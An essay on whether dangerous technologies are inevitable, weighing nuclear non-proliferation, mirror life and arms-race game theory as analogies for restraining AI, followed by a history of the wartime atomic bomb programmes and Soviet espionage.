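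Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on the American hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It never got past the planning stage. A government that could already destroy any city with a far smaller bomb had little use for one that size. If the bomb was feasible, it is a counterexample to the slogan that any war-making device that can be built will be built, but not to more careful versions such as Bostrom's, which covers only important basic capabilities.

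Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is the clearest case of scientists holding back because of danger. Biologists worried about their own experiments, observed a moratorium, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026) notes that they lifted the moratorium once they had guidelines, and that the technique's benefits turned out to be transformative. Because they held back only briefly, and did so to make the work safer, the episode is a good precedent for a pause but a poor one for a permanent ban.

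Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. Fear of harm to the child is part of the reason, but many people also object on moral grounds. Barnett and colleagues fairly reply that cloning would take too long to give anyone an advantage. A government that banned it in 1997 gave its rivals no advantage they could have used by 2026.

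### The wave of nuclear states that never came

The same reply doesn't work for nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues themselves chose as a test. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, reviews the record in Asterisk. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far given in to the temptation. Most experts agreed. Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that the overwhelming majority described the bomb's spread to more countries as inevitable.

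In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight more countries to acquire them within about ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never have. After India's test in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since then, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

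Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and ten have built their own, counting South Africa. Maas estimates that there have been 31 to 38 programmes, so between a quarter and a third succeeded. Because some never got past discussion, the share of serious attempts that succeeded must be higher. Maas's estimate is still the closest we have to a full list of cases, including the failures.

Robichaud thinks that technology was rarely the main obstacle to building a bomb, since North Korea and Pakistan both built one despite being poor. He credits three things that made a bomb harder to get, riskier to pursue or less useful. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on condition that they did without nuclear weapons. After 1974, countries that exported nuclear equipment tightened their controls. States that cheated risked sanctions or military attack, such as Israel's bombing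 of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud suspects that a norm against acquiring the bomb mattered even more. The norm grew out of horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and almost every state has endorsed it by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Danger was therefore only part of the reason. A defender of the inevitability thesis could point out that a country under American protection already had much of what a bomb would have given it, so nuclear weapons did have a substitute. But that substitute existed because governments had decided to offer it. If governments can create substitutes, a technology that currently has none is not necessarily unstoppable.

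Of all the cases, this record is the strongest evidence against the view that dangerous technologies arrive despite efforts to prevent them. The two strongest powers tried to stop a weapon of overwhelming military value from spreading, and they mostly succeeded. This evidence has two serious limits, however. The bomb already existed, so most states turned down a copy of a weapon their protectors had. Prevention also failed with India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, which all acquired the bomb after governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Robichaud thinks a patient cheater would probably succeed even now.

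Whether controls on a dangerous technology count as a success depends on how many failures the world can survive. AI Impacts makes this point about nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as worrying as one. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everybody, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be good enough, and neither would controls like those that let four more states get nuclear weapons in half a century.

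### A test still under way

Nobody has created mirror-image bacteria, which would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), 38 researchers from 10 countries warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that such bacteria might invade ecosystems and cause disease in people, animals and plants. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it, and that they don't believe anyone is actively pursuing it now. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to Science Focus.

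Support for holding back has grown since the warning. ECOticias reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, had said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups that work on biological risks, reported that by July 2026 an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation had jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms. The British government had also promised to work on reducing the risk. None of these recommendations and promises makes it illegal to create mirror bacteria.

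Scientists still disagree about the danger. The risks seem less well characterised than *Nuclear Before Trinity* says. One point raised at a National Academies workshop in September 2025 was that significant evidence for assessing the threat is missing. Researchers also disagree about which research should stop, because mirror-image molecules, unlike mirror organisms, already exist and may be useful in medicine. *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses a commentary that *Nature* published that same month on whether research into the molecular biology should stop as well.

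So far this restraint has required little sacrifice. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, reports that most experts think mirror organisms are one to three decades away, and nobody has found much use for them. The warning came early enough for researchers to change course before they had a product, a company or a rival to worry about. If the organisms become feasible and somebody finds a profitable use for them, we will learn much more about whether the restraint can last.

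### Restraint that was cheap or temporary

A sceptic can explain away many of the cases in Maas's list. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Conflicts of interest among France's ruling elite ended the country's work on hovertrains. People who drop a project because it costs too much, or because something else does the job, haven't resisted a temptation in the sense that AI Impacts means. Maas accepts that reasons like these explain some of his cases, and claims only that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure decided a few of the others.

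Many of the other cases were only delays. Japan's rulers, for example, banned firearms for 250 years, but the country has them today. Two of Maas's examples come from AI itself. He suggests that early funding for symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, by decades. And in the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing. The technology came later in both cases, which is evidence that it would arrive eventually, but not on a fixed schedule. These cases show that funding decisions may have shifted the date of modern AI by decades, although neither decision was a response to danger.

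### Replies to the claim that AI's future is already written

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) replies to Barnett and colleagues. His company, Workshop Labs, builds AI models meant to serve individual users, so he has a stake in the argument, as they do. He starts with the Aztecs, whom they cite as proof that separate societies arrive at the same inventions. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He seems right that a society can have an invention without making full use of it. But the Aztecs had no rival with carts until the Spanish came, so we can't learn much from their example about what happens under competition.

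Drago's better argument is that choices which made little commercial sense at the time brought general AI decades closer. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. If he is right, the timing of general AI was never fixed. But showing that people can speed up a technology doesn't show that they can stop it, and Drago isn't proposing to stop AI. He wants companies to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, much as governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with coal.

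Drago also calls the thesis unfalsifiable. Its defenders can say that a technology nobody built can't have offered a decisive advantage, or that someone will build it later. This complaint is fair against the claim that a technology will eventually arrive, because that claim has no deadline and none of the six cases can refute it. It is less fair against the stronger forms of the thesis, because we can test them against what people believed beforehand. In the early 1960s, Healey, Kennedy and most of the experts predicted that capable states would find the bomb too attractive to refuse, and they were wrong.

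He also argues that people who truly thought an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company might sincerely believe that somebody will automate most jobs and still recruit people because it wants to be the one that profits.

The journalist Garrison Lovely is more ambitious than Drago and thinks that people could stop the attempt to make human workers obsolete. Writing in 2026 about his book *Obsolete*, he admits that the vast sums going into AI are the best reason to think the attempt will succeed and that nobody can prevent it. The Nuclear Freeze movement, which campaigned in the 1980s against building more nuclear weapons, helped change his mind. He credits it with changing President Reagan's position on arms control, and now considers stopping AI "ambitious, but eminently achievable". The movement is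 good evidence that public pressure can change a government's policy. But it dealt with weapons that already existed, and by Robichaud's figures the two superpowers still had 57,000 of them aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

Maas is more cautious than either of them about applying the history to AI. He thinks restraint by a single party was easier when a technology was far from paying off and had no profitable uses in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI has these features only weakly or not at all. It also lacks many of the features that have made international weapons bans possible, he says, and he regards restraint as a backup strategy. The most serious obstacle to restraint may be that AI companies can sell each model and use the money to build the next one.

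## The case that rivalry, not technology, made the weapons hard to avoid

West Germany never built an atomic bomb, while the Soviet Union had one four years after Hiroshima. The physics was the same for both, but they differed in whom they feared and in whether a stronger ally had promised to protect them. This suggests a third position, that a dangerous technology is close to unavoidable when rivals expect a decisive advantage from it, and avoidable otherwise. A decisive advantage is one large enough for its owner to dictate terms to a rival.

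Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they say that prevention fails if a technology offers quick and overwhelming gains. But they treat competition as permanent, whereas on the conditional view it varies, and governments can sometimes change it.

### How competition selects technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how technology could follow a fairly fixed path even though people make choices at every step. He called the mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies, and some of these make them richer or stronger in war. Societies that adopt these technologies conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. Useful technologies therefore spread, including some that most people would rather not have.

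Japan's long ban on firearms fits this account. Its rulers could keep the ban while no foreign power threatened them, but after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

Bertram similarly argues in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a state or culture will survive. This selection can be slow, because a state that falls behind may still last a long time. Dafoe thinks that people who stress choice and people who stress inevitability can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. Competition may matter more than anyone's preferences over centuries and across the whole world, but less than the preferences of a few officials over ten years in one country.

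The pressure also seems to vary over time. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, reports that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states and they compete more. Shifts in the balance of power came before the changes in adoption, as we would expect if competition were the cause. But adoption includes taking up technologies that already exist elsewhere, and we can't infer from its speed whether countries would have left a weapon unbuilt if they had competed less.

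Dafoe's mechanism has a similar gap, because selection can only favour a technology that some society already has. In 1939 no country had an atomic bomb, so governments had to act on what they expected the bomb to do and what they thought their rivals were doing.

### Two states and one weapon

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began by mistake, cites two political scientists for the idea. John Herz argued in 1950 that states with no authority above them can't be sure of one another's intentions, so they arm themselves, which alarms their neighbours. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions applied to a secret atomic bomb programme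 in the 1940s.

In a small example, two states, A and B, can each build a new weapon or hold back. A higher number means a better outcome for the state that gets it.

| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and so does B whatever A does. Both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intelligence about the rival doesn't help, because A would build even if it were certain that B was holding back. President Truman's decision in 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb is often explained in roughly these terms.

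Now suppose that building alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the weapon is less useful than it seemed, other countries would punish whoever built it, or it might endanger its builder. Everything else stays the same.

| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A builds | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A now gets 2 from building. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 3p from holding back, which is more than 2 only if p is more than two-thirds. At 70% A expects 2.1 and holds back, while at 60% it expects 1.8 and builds. A small change in an intelligence estimate can therefore determine whether the weapon is built.

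If building alone is worth T, and T is less than 3, holding back is better when p is greater than 2 / (5 − T). With T at 2.5, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will hold back. Once T reaches 3, holding back is never the better choice, however much A trusts B. This makes the conditional position more exact. Rivals build regardless of what they believe about each other if the prize for building alone is large enough, and otherwise their choice depends on those beliefs.

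The second version also shows how a security dilemma can start between two states that would both rather hold back. Suppose each thinks the other is 70% likely to hold back. A then begins some research in case B is cheating. B notices and lowers its estimate to 60%, so building becomes its better choice. When A finds out, it builds too. Neither wanted the weapon for its own sake, and each can justify its actions by pointing to the other's behaviour.

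The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a lot, including the possibility that the states choose more than once. If they faced the first version repeatedly, a state that broke mutual restraint would gain 1 point in the first round (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 point in every later round in which both built (2 instead of 3). Restraint could then last if both states cared enough about the later rounds. But a state that expects its new weapon to end the rivalry permanently has no later rounds to worry about. This is a good reason to define the conditional position in terms of a *decisive* advantage, not just a useful one.

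### Races against rivals who weren't racing

Beliefs about a rival mattered a great deal in the late 1950s, when American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and a young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect.

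In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". In the example's terms, he had persuaded the Americans that p was close to zero, and they built missiles in response. The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb was the same kind of mistake.

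*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the error brought the development and stockpiling of these missiles forward by about five years. That seems plausible, and it is evidence that the timing wasn't fixed. But the Soviet Union had successfully tested such a missile before the United States did, and it later built up a large force of its own, so the missiles would probably have existed without the mistake.

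The essay's other examples include the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. The United States built more than 2,500 bombers while American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range ones. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. Because the essay's examples were chosen to illustrate mistaken races, they can't show how common such races are. The essay also mentions a case in which Americans underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

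### Who recognised the danger, and when

In both versions of the example, the two states know that they would be better off if neither had the weapon. The governments of 1945 probably did not agree on even that much. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, an article published online in January 2026 in the *European Journal of International Relations*, bases its account of the bomb on this disagreement. Here, to "macrosecuritise" something is to persuade people that it threatens all of humanity and calls for extraordinary measures.

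When nuclear weapons were first developed, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time people widely accepted that the weapons could destroy civilisation, armed forces, alliances and defence policies had come to depend on them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, when people know least about the harm it will do.

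*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) had already suggested that such persuasion is difficult because states easily cast each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for threats on other scales. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied the 1940s talks on atomic energy and traced part of the difficulty to how policy makers think in a world of sovereign states. If that is right, rivalry not only tempts governments to accept a danger they can see but also makes a shared danger harder to see, because their attention is on each other.

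All this complicates the phrase "recognised danger". If it means harm that developers or their governments foresaw before they finished, the bomb qualifies, because everyone in charge knew that it could destroy a city and wanted it for that reason. Some of the scientists also foresaw the danger of an arms rivalry. In July 1945, seventy of them signed a petition by Szilard, warning that if rival powers possessed such weapons without controls, cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". But the governments that could have acted on this warning did not agree about it. The bomb is therefore a case of people going ahead despite a danger that some of them recognised. It would support the inevitability thesis more strongly if everyone had accepted the danger and nobody could stop.

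Wider agreement might still not have been enough. *Nuclear Weapons*, the Arms Control Association's review of David Holloway's history of the same name, says Holloway depicts world leaders who knew how devastating the bomb would be but could not resist the power they thought it gave them. That fits the first version of the example, in which knowing the danger changes nothing.

### Why the weapons stayed

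Rivalry may explain why governments built the bomb without fully explaining why they kept it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a country's nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. To disarm for good, a country would have to dismantle all of these and let some of the practical know-how fade. South Africa gave up its six warheads, so disarmament is possible, but none of the larger nuclear powers has done it.

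The lock-in article adds that nuclear weapons are widely believed to make major wars less frequent, but to make war far worse if deterrence fails. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A leader who serves five years faces a risk of about 5%, and may think that risk worth taking to avoid an ordinary war between great powers. Over a century the risk is 63%, and over three centuries it is 95%. Each government gets the benefit now and leaves most of the risk to its successors, who then face the same choice.

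An earlier paper by Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason. He argues that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but if governments kept cutting it quickly enough, the total risk over time could stay well below 100%.

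People don't necessarily act on a danger they recognise, either. Rendall cites surveys in which Americans and Russians rated nuclear war surprisingly likely. Yet most people don't name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues explained in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about.

Because of lock-in, a weapon that was built through chance and a mistaken fear could become just as hard to remove as one that was inevitable. This weakens the common argument that the thousands of warheads that still exist prove nobody could have prevented the bomb.

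### Whether rivalry is a choice or a constant

People who stress choice object that the conditional position takes rivalry for granted, even though people create rivalries. The United States sold Britain long-range missiles, which no government would do for a country it saw as a rival in the sense of the example. British missiles could have done as much damage as Soviet ones, so the United States treated the two countries differently because of its relationship with each. The attempt to control atomic weapons after the war failed partly because the United States had little interest and Stalin was distrustful, and other leaders might have behaved differently. Dotson (2015) also cites research on the social processes that lead people to believe a technology is unavoidable. In the second version of the example, such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because a state that is sure its rival will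 build has good reason to build as well.

This objection is right about where rivalry comes from, but it is less useful to someone who has to make decisions during a rivalry. A physicist in 1942 couldn't undo the choices that had led to the war. Governments can do more, especially before a crisis, because they can change what each side stands to gain. In the first version, a treaty that reliably took 2 points from a lone builder would turn the game into the second version. The states would still have to trust each other, but trust would now affect the outcome.

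Defenders of inevitability can reply that rivalry is too common for the condition to matter. Bertram observes that peaceful coexistence has been uncommon in human history. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states should absorb small ones. If at least two powerful states are always competing, then "unavoidable under rivalry" means much the same as "unavoidable".

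That may be true over centuries, but the condition requires more than rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout the Cold War, yet both abandoned radiological weapons and worked to stop the bomb from spreading. The first version applied only if each expected a *decisive* advantage, and few technologies offer one. Those expectations depended on what governments believed about the weapon and about each other, and they were often wrong about both.

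## How independent were the wartime atomic programmes?

People who call the atomic bomb inevitable usually start from the fact that five countries worked on it during the Second World War. If those programmes were independent, the bomb would resemble the telephone, which several inventors were close to inventing at the same time. But the programmes are weaker evidence of inevitability if they mostly relied on the same discoveries, people and stolen documents, because one missing source could have held them all back.

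The wartime atomic programmes were only partly independent. Physicists in different countries had some of the key ideas separately, often within months of one another. But only the Manhattan Project built a weapon during the war, and information stolen from it helped the Soviet Union a great deal in becoming the second country to build one.

### Which country had which idea

Physicists had to work out several ideas before any government needed a factory. The table follows Ord's account of these ideas, with additions from the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* and retold the story in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

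| Step | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutron chain reaction | Fermi and Oppenheimer, early 1939 | Szilard, 1933, in secret | After the French papers of spring 1939 | Landau, 1934 | No date in Ord |
| Fission | From Hahn's paper | From Hahn's paper | Hahn, December 1938 | From Hahn's paper | From Hahn's paper |
| Element 94 as bomb material | May 1940, alone | Early 1941, apparently alone | July 1940, apparently alone | 1943, through spies | No date in Ord |
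| Judgement that a bomb was practicable | Autumn 1941, from the British | 1940 to 1941, alone | Decided against a large effort in 1942 | Physicists' calculation by 1941, starting from a British paper; government persuaded in 1942, partly by spies | No date in Ord |
| Finished bomb | July 1945, with British help | 1952, after sharing in the American project | Never | August 1949, from the American design | Never |

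Szilard and Landau separately had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one, so it is a case of multiple discovery. But the idea can't have been obvious, because Ord knows of nobody else who had it before 1939. Landau did little with it, although he mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who later helped to start the British programme.

Scientists took surprisingly long to recognise fission. Fermi's team split uranium nuclei in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize for this supposed achievement in 1938. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation in 1934, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Physicists and chemists all over the world missed fission until Hahn discovered it four years later. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, the first physicists to hear of his discovery,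 worked out the basic theory within weeks.

This delay is some evidence against the view that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. The experiment was possible in 1934, and the explanation seemed simple afterwards. If Fermi's team had understood its results, governments might have known about fission five years before the war instead of eight months.

After Hahn published his discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Their speed is good evidence that the idea was obvious once fission was known. But because they were all responding to the same news, it isn't evidence that fission itself was due to be discovered in 1938.

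The best example of independent discovery concerns element 94, now called plutonium. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that it should be usable in a bomb, before anyone had isolated the element, and kept this secret. German physicists reached the same conclusion two months later, and British physicists in early 1941. The Americans published their discovery of the neighbouring element 93 in 1940, which was a useful clue, but Ord thinks the countries that hadn't yet reached the conclusion about element 94 didn't notice the clue. Soviet physicists missed the importance of element 94 until spies reported it in 1943.

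A government also had to believe that a bomb was feasible, which depended on how much fissile material the bomb would need. The first published estimate, by Francis Perrin in Paris in May 1939, was many tons. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less. A British committee agreed in its MAUD report, and by late summer 1941 the British government had decided to go ahead.

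The American programme had overlooked the approach behind this calculation for two years, until the British explained it. So although the United States built the bomb, it did not work out independently that a uranium bomb was practicable.

Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, did a similar calculation by 1941, and Ord counts theirs as the only other team that definitely found the right approach. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that they had started from a paper Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls's work with Frisch was based on the same paper, which makes the duplication look less independent. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish the paper. Germany invaded the Soviet Union before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their result.

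### One bomb and several laboratories

Ord divides the work on the bomb into insight, which a few very talented people can supply, and grind, which takes money and large numbers of workers. People in several countries had the insight, but only the United States paid for the grind.

By the middle of the war, Britain's atomic programme had merged with the American one, leaving one very large project and three small ones in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes the Manhattan Project as a joint undertaking of the United States, Britain and Canada, with scientists who had fled from all over Europe. It had 125,000 workers. Holloway reports an estimate of about 1,000 people for the whole German project, and thinks the Soviet one was no bigger in early 1945. Japan had about 100 researchers.

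Germany had started as early as anyone. But its physicists concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite was no use in a reactor, and they never discovered the mistake. The British made the same error but learned of it from the Americans. The German programme then depended on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, a German team came very close to a working reactor. Even a working reactor would have left them a long way from a bomb.

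It isn't clear how well the German physicists understood what a bomb required. After the war the Allies held several of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, heard about Hiroshima on the six o'clock news, he doubted that it was an atomic bomb. By nine he accepted that it was, but he was very unclear about how much fissile material it would have needed.

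The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew the answer all along and hid it to keep the bomb from Hitler. Peierls, once his assistant, said Heisenberg was simply bad at arithmetic. Holloway mentions a third possibility, that Heisenberg was not eager enough to work it out. Whatever the reason, the calculation that persuaded the British and American governments seems to have played no part in German decisions.

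Japan gave its programme moderate support from 1941, but had trouble obtaining uranium. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, neither German nor Japanese spies infiltrated the American project. Physicists in both countries heard little more than rumours of it.

Germany and Japan therefore had the most independent wartime programmes, and neither came near to a bomb. Their isolation may not be why they failed, since both spent little on the bomb, Germany lost the war before the Manhattan Project had dropped one, and Japan lost before it could have matched the project. But their failure does mean that no other country has shown it could build an atomic bomb without American results or the knowledge that the Americans had succeeded.

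### What the programmes shared

All five programmes started from published science. Hahn's paper was the most important, followed by two from Joliot-Curie's team in March and April 1939. The April paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 30 April, "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast". The secret German meeting on fission took place on 29 April, the day before the article came out. Ord dates the article to 29 April too, but that was the date of the physicists' conference it described.

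Publishing a result didn't guarantee that other programmes would use it. In 1940 an American journal published Soviet physicists' accurate account of the reactor material that the Germans had measured wrongly. As far as Ord can tell, the Germans never noticed. Counting every published paper as a shared input therefore exaggerates how much the programmes learned from one another.

The programmes also drew on the same international community of 1930s physicists, which the war divided into national teams. Hitler's persecution of Jewish scientists drove many of them abroad, which strengthened the American project and weakened the German one. Peierls moved from Heisenberg's circle to Birmingham. Khariton, who became scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, had taken his doctorate at Cambridge. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of two scientists on the committee that oversaw the Soviet bomb after the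 war, had spent about twelve years there.

Soviet scientists were the most cut off. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, recalled that Stalin's purges had made personal contact with them almost impossible after 1937. News of Western research also reached them late. Their work on chain reactions was therefore more independent than the British and American work, at least until the spies began reporting.

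Some sharing between the Americans and the Soviets was official. The two countries were allies, and the United States sent the Soviet Union huge quantities of goods and industrial information. Soviet officials openly asked for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans agreed but deliberately sent impure uranium.

Some of these shared inputs weaken the case for inevitability more than others. If the United States had had no bomb programme, any government could still have read Hahn's published paper and built on it, but there would have been no American designs to steal and no Hiroshima to prove that the bomb worked. To judge whether others would have built the bomb without the Americans, we need to know how much the Soviet Union relied on things that only the Americans could provide.

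### The Soviet project and its spies

The Soviet Union began official work on uranium in 1939 and more or less stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. That autumn its intelligence service obtained the main findings of the MAUD report, probably from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister. Moscow did not act on them at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Holloway thinks that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the material seemed too good. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, gives Beria more credit, arguing that he directed the atomic spying from the start of the war and first alerted Stalin in early 1942.

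Another clue for Soviet physicists was that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, says that they noticed this in 1940. That date seems too early, because American journals were still printing important work that year, including the paper on element 93. According to Peierls's summary of Holloway's book, Georgii Flerov, a young physicist who was urging his government to resume nuclear research, noticed the silence. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. OSTI gives the same date, and the Nuclear Museum's timeline of Flerov's life gives the same year.

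The confusion may have arisen because Flerov and a colleague made a discovery about fission in 1940 and no Americans responded. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, who worked in the Soviet programme, as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. The silence could have begun in 1940 without anyone drawing that conclusion until later. The date matters because the MAUD findings had been in Moscow for about six months by April 1942, so Flerov's inference, though his own, wasn't the Soviet government's first warning.

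On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Soviet experts had assumed that nobody could make such a weapon in the foreseeable future. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, intelligence reports changed this view. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the project, read the MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

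The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project that Moscow also instructed its New York station to treat the bomb as a leading priority. In spring 1943 an unidentified source supplied summaries of 237 secret American papers. By 1944 Kurchatov was working from about 3,000 pages of recent material, and one Soviet estimate puts the eventual total at 10,000 pages. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes Kurchatov's opinion that espionage let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

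The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and committed communist. Physics World describes how Peierls took him on as an assistant in Birmingham. Peierls, who had contributed to the British breakthrough, thus unknowingly contributed to the leak as well. Fuchs later joined the British scientists at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also spied there at the same time, and none of the three knew about the others. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that historians had identified another, Oscar Seborer. Several sources who didn't know each other were especially useful to a government as suspicious as Stalin's, because each could confirm what the others reported.

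In his list of what the spies supplied, Ord dates Fuchs's very detailed description of the plutonium bomb to October 1945. According to Holloway's book, Fuchs had already provided a detailed description in June. If so, the Soviet Union had the design before the Americans tested it.

The Soviet project remained small. Ord estimates that it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and wartime recruitment was slow. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory". Beria's security services kept spying, and on 2 October Merkulov (1944) assured him in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* that they were seeking more detailed information about uranium work abroad. By then Soviet leaders had known for three years that British scientists thought a bomb was practicable, but they had still not committed serious resources to building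 one.

### From Hiroshima to August 1949

Hiroshima led Stalin to make the atomic bomb a priority. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he set up a special committee under Beria to run the project. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the project's status as a high-priority industrial effort from that decision. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some capacity, about half of them finding or mining uranium.

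Part of the reason was that Stalin now knew that enough money and labour would produce a bomb. He also knew that his main rival had one and had used it. We can't separate the effect of the proof from that of the threat, because both came at once, with Hiroshima.

The Americans gave away more on 12 August, when they published the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had made the bomb. They left out some of the most important details. The Soviets had already stolen much of what was in the report, so they used it mainly to confirm what their spies had told them.

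Uranium was harder to get than information. According to Gordin, General Groves secretly controlled 97% of the world's known supply, though Groves himself put it at about 90%. The Soviet Union had not properly looked for its own deposits, and in August 1945 it did not know where it would find enough uranium.

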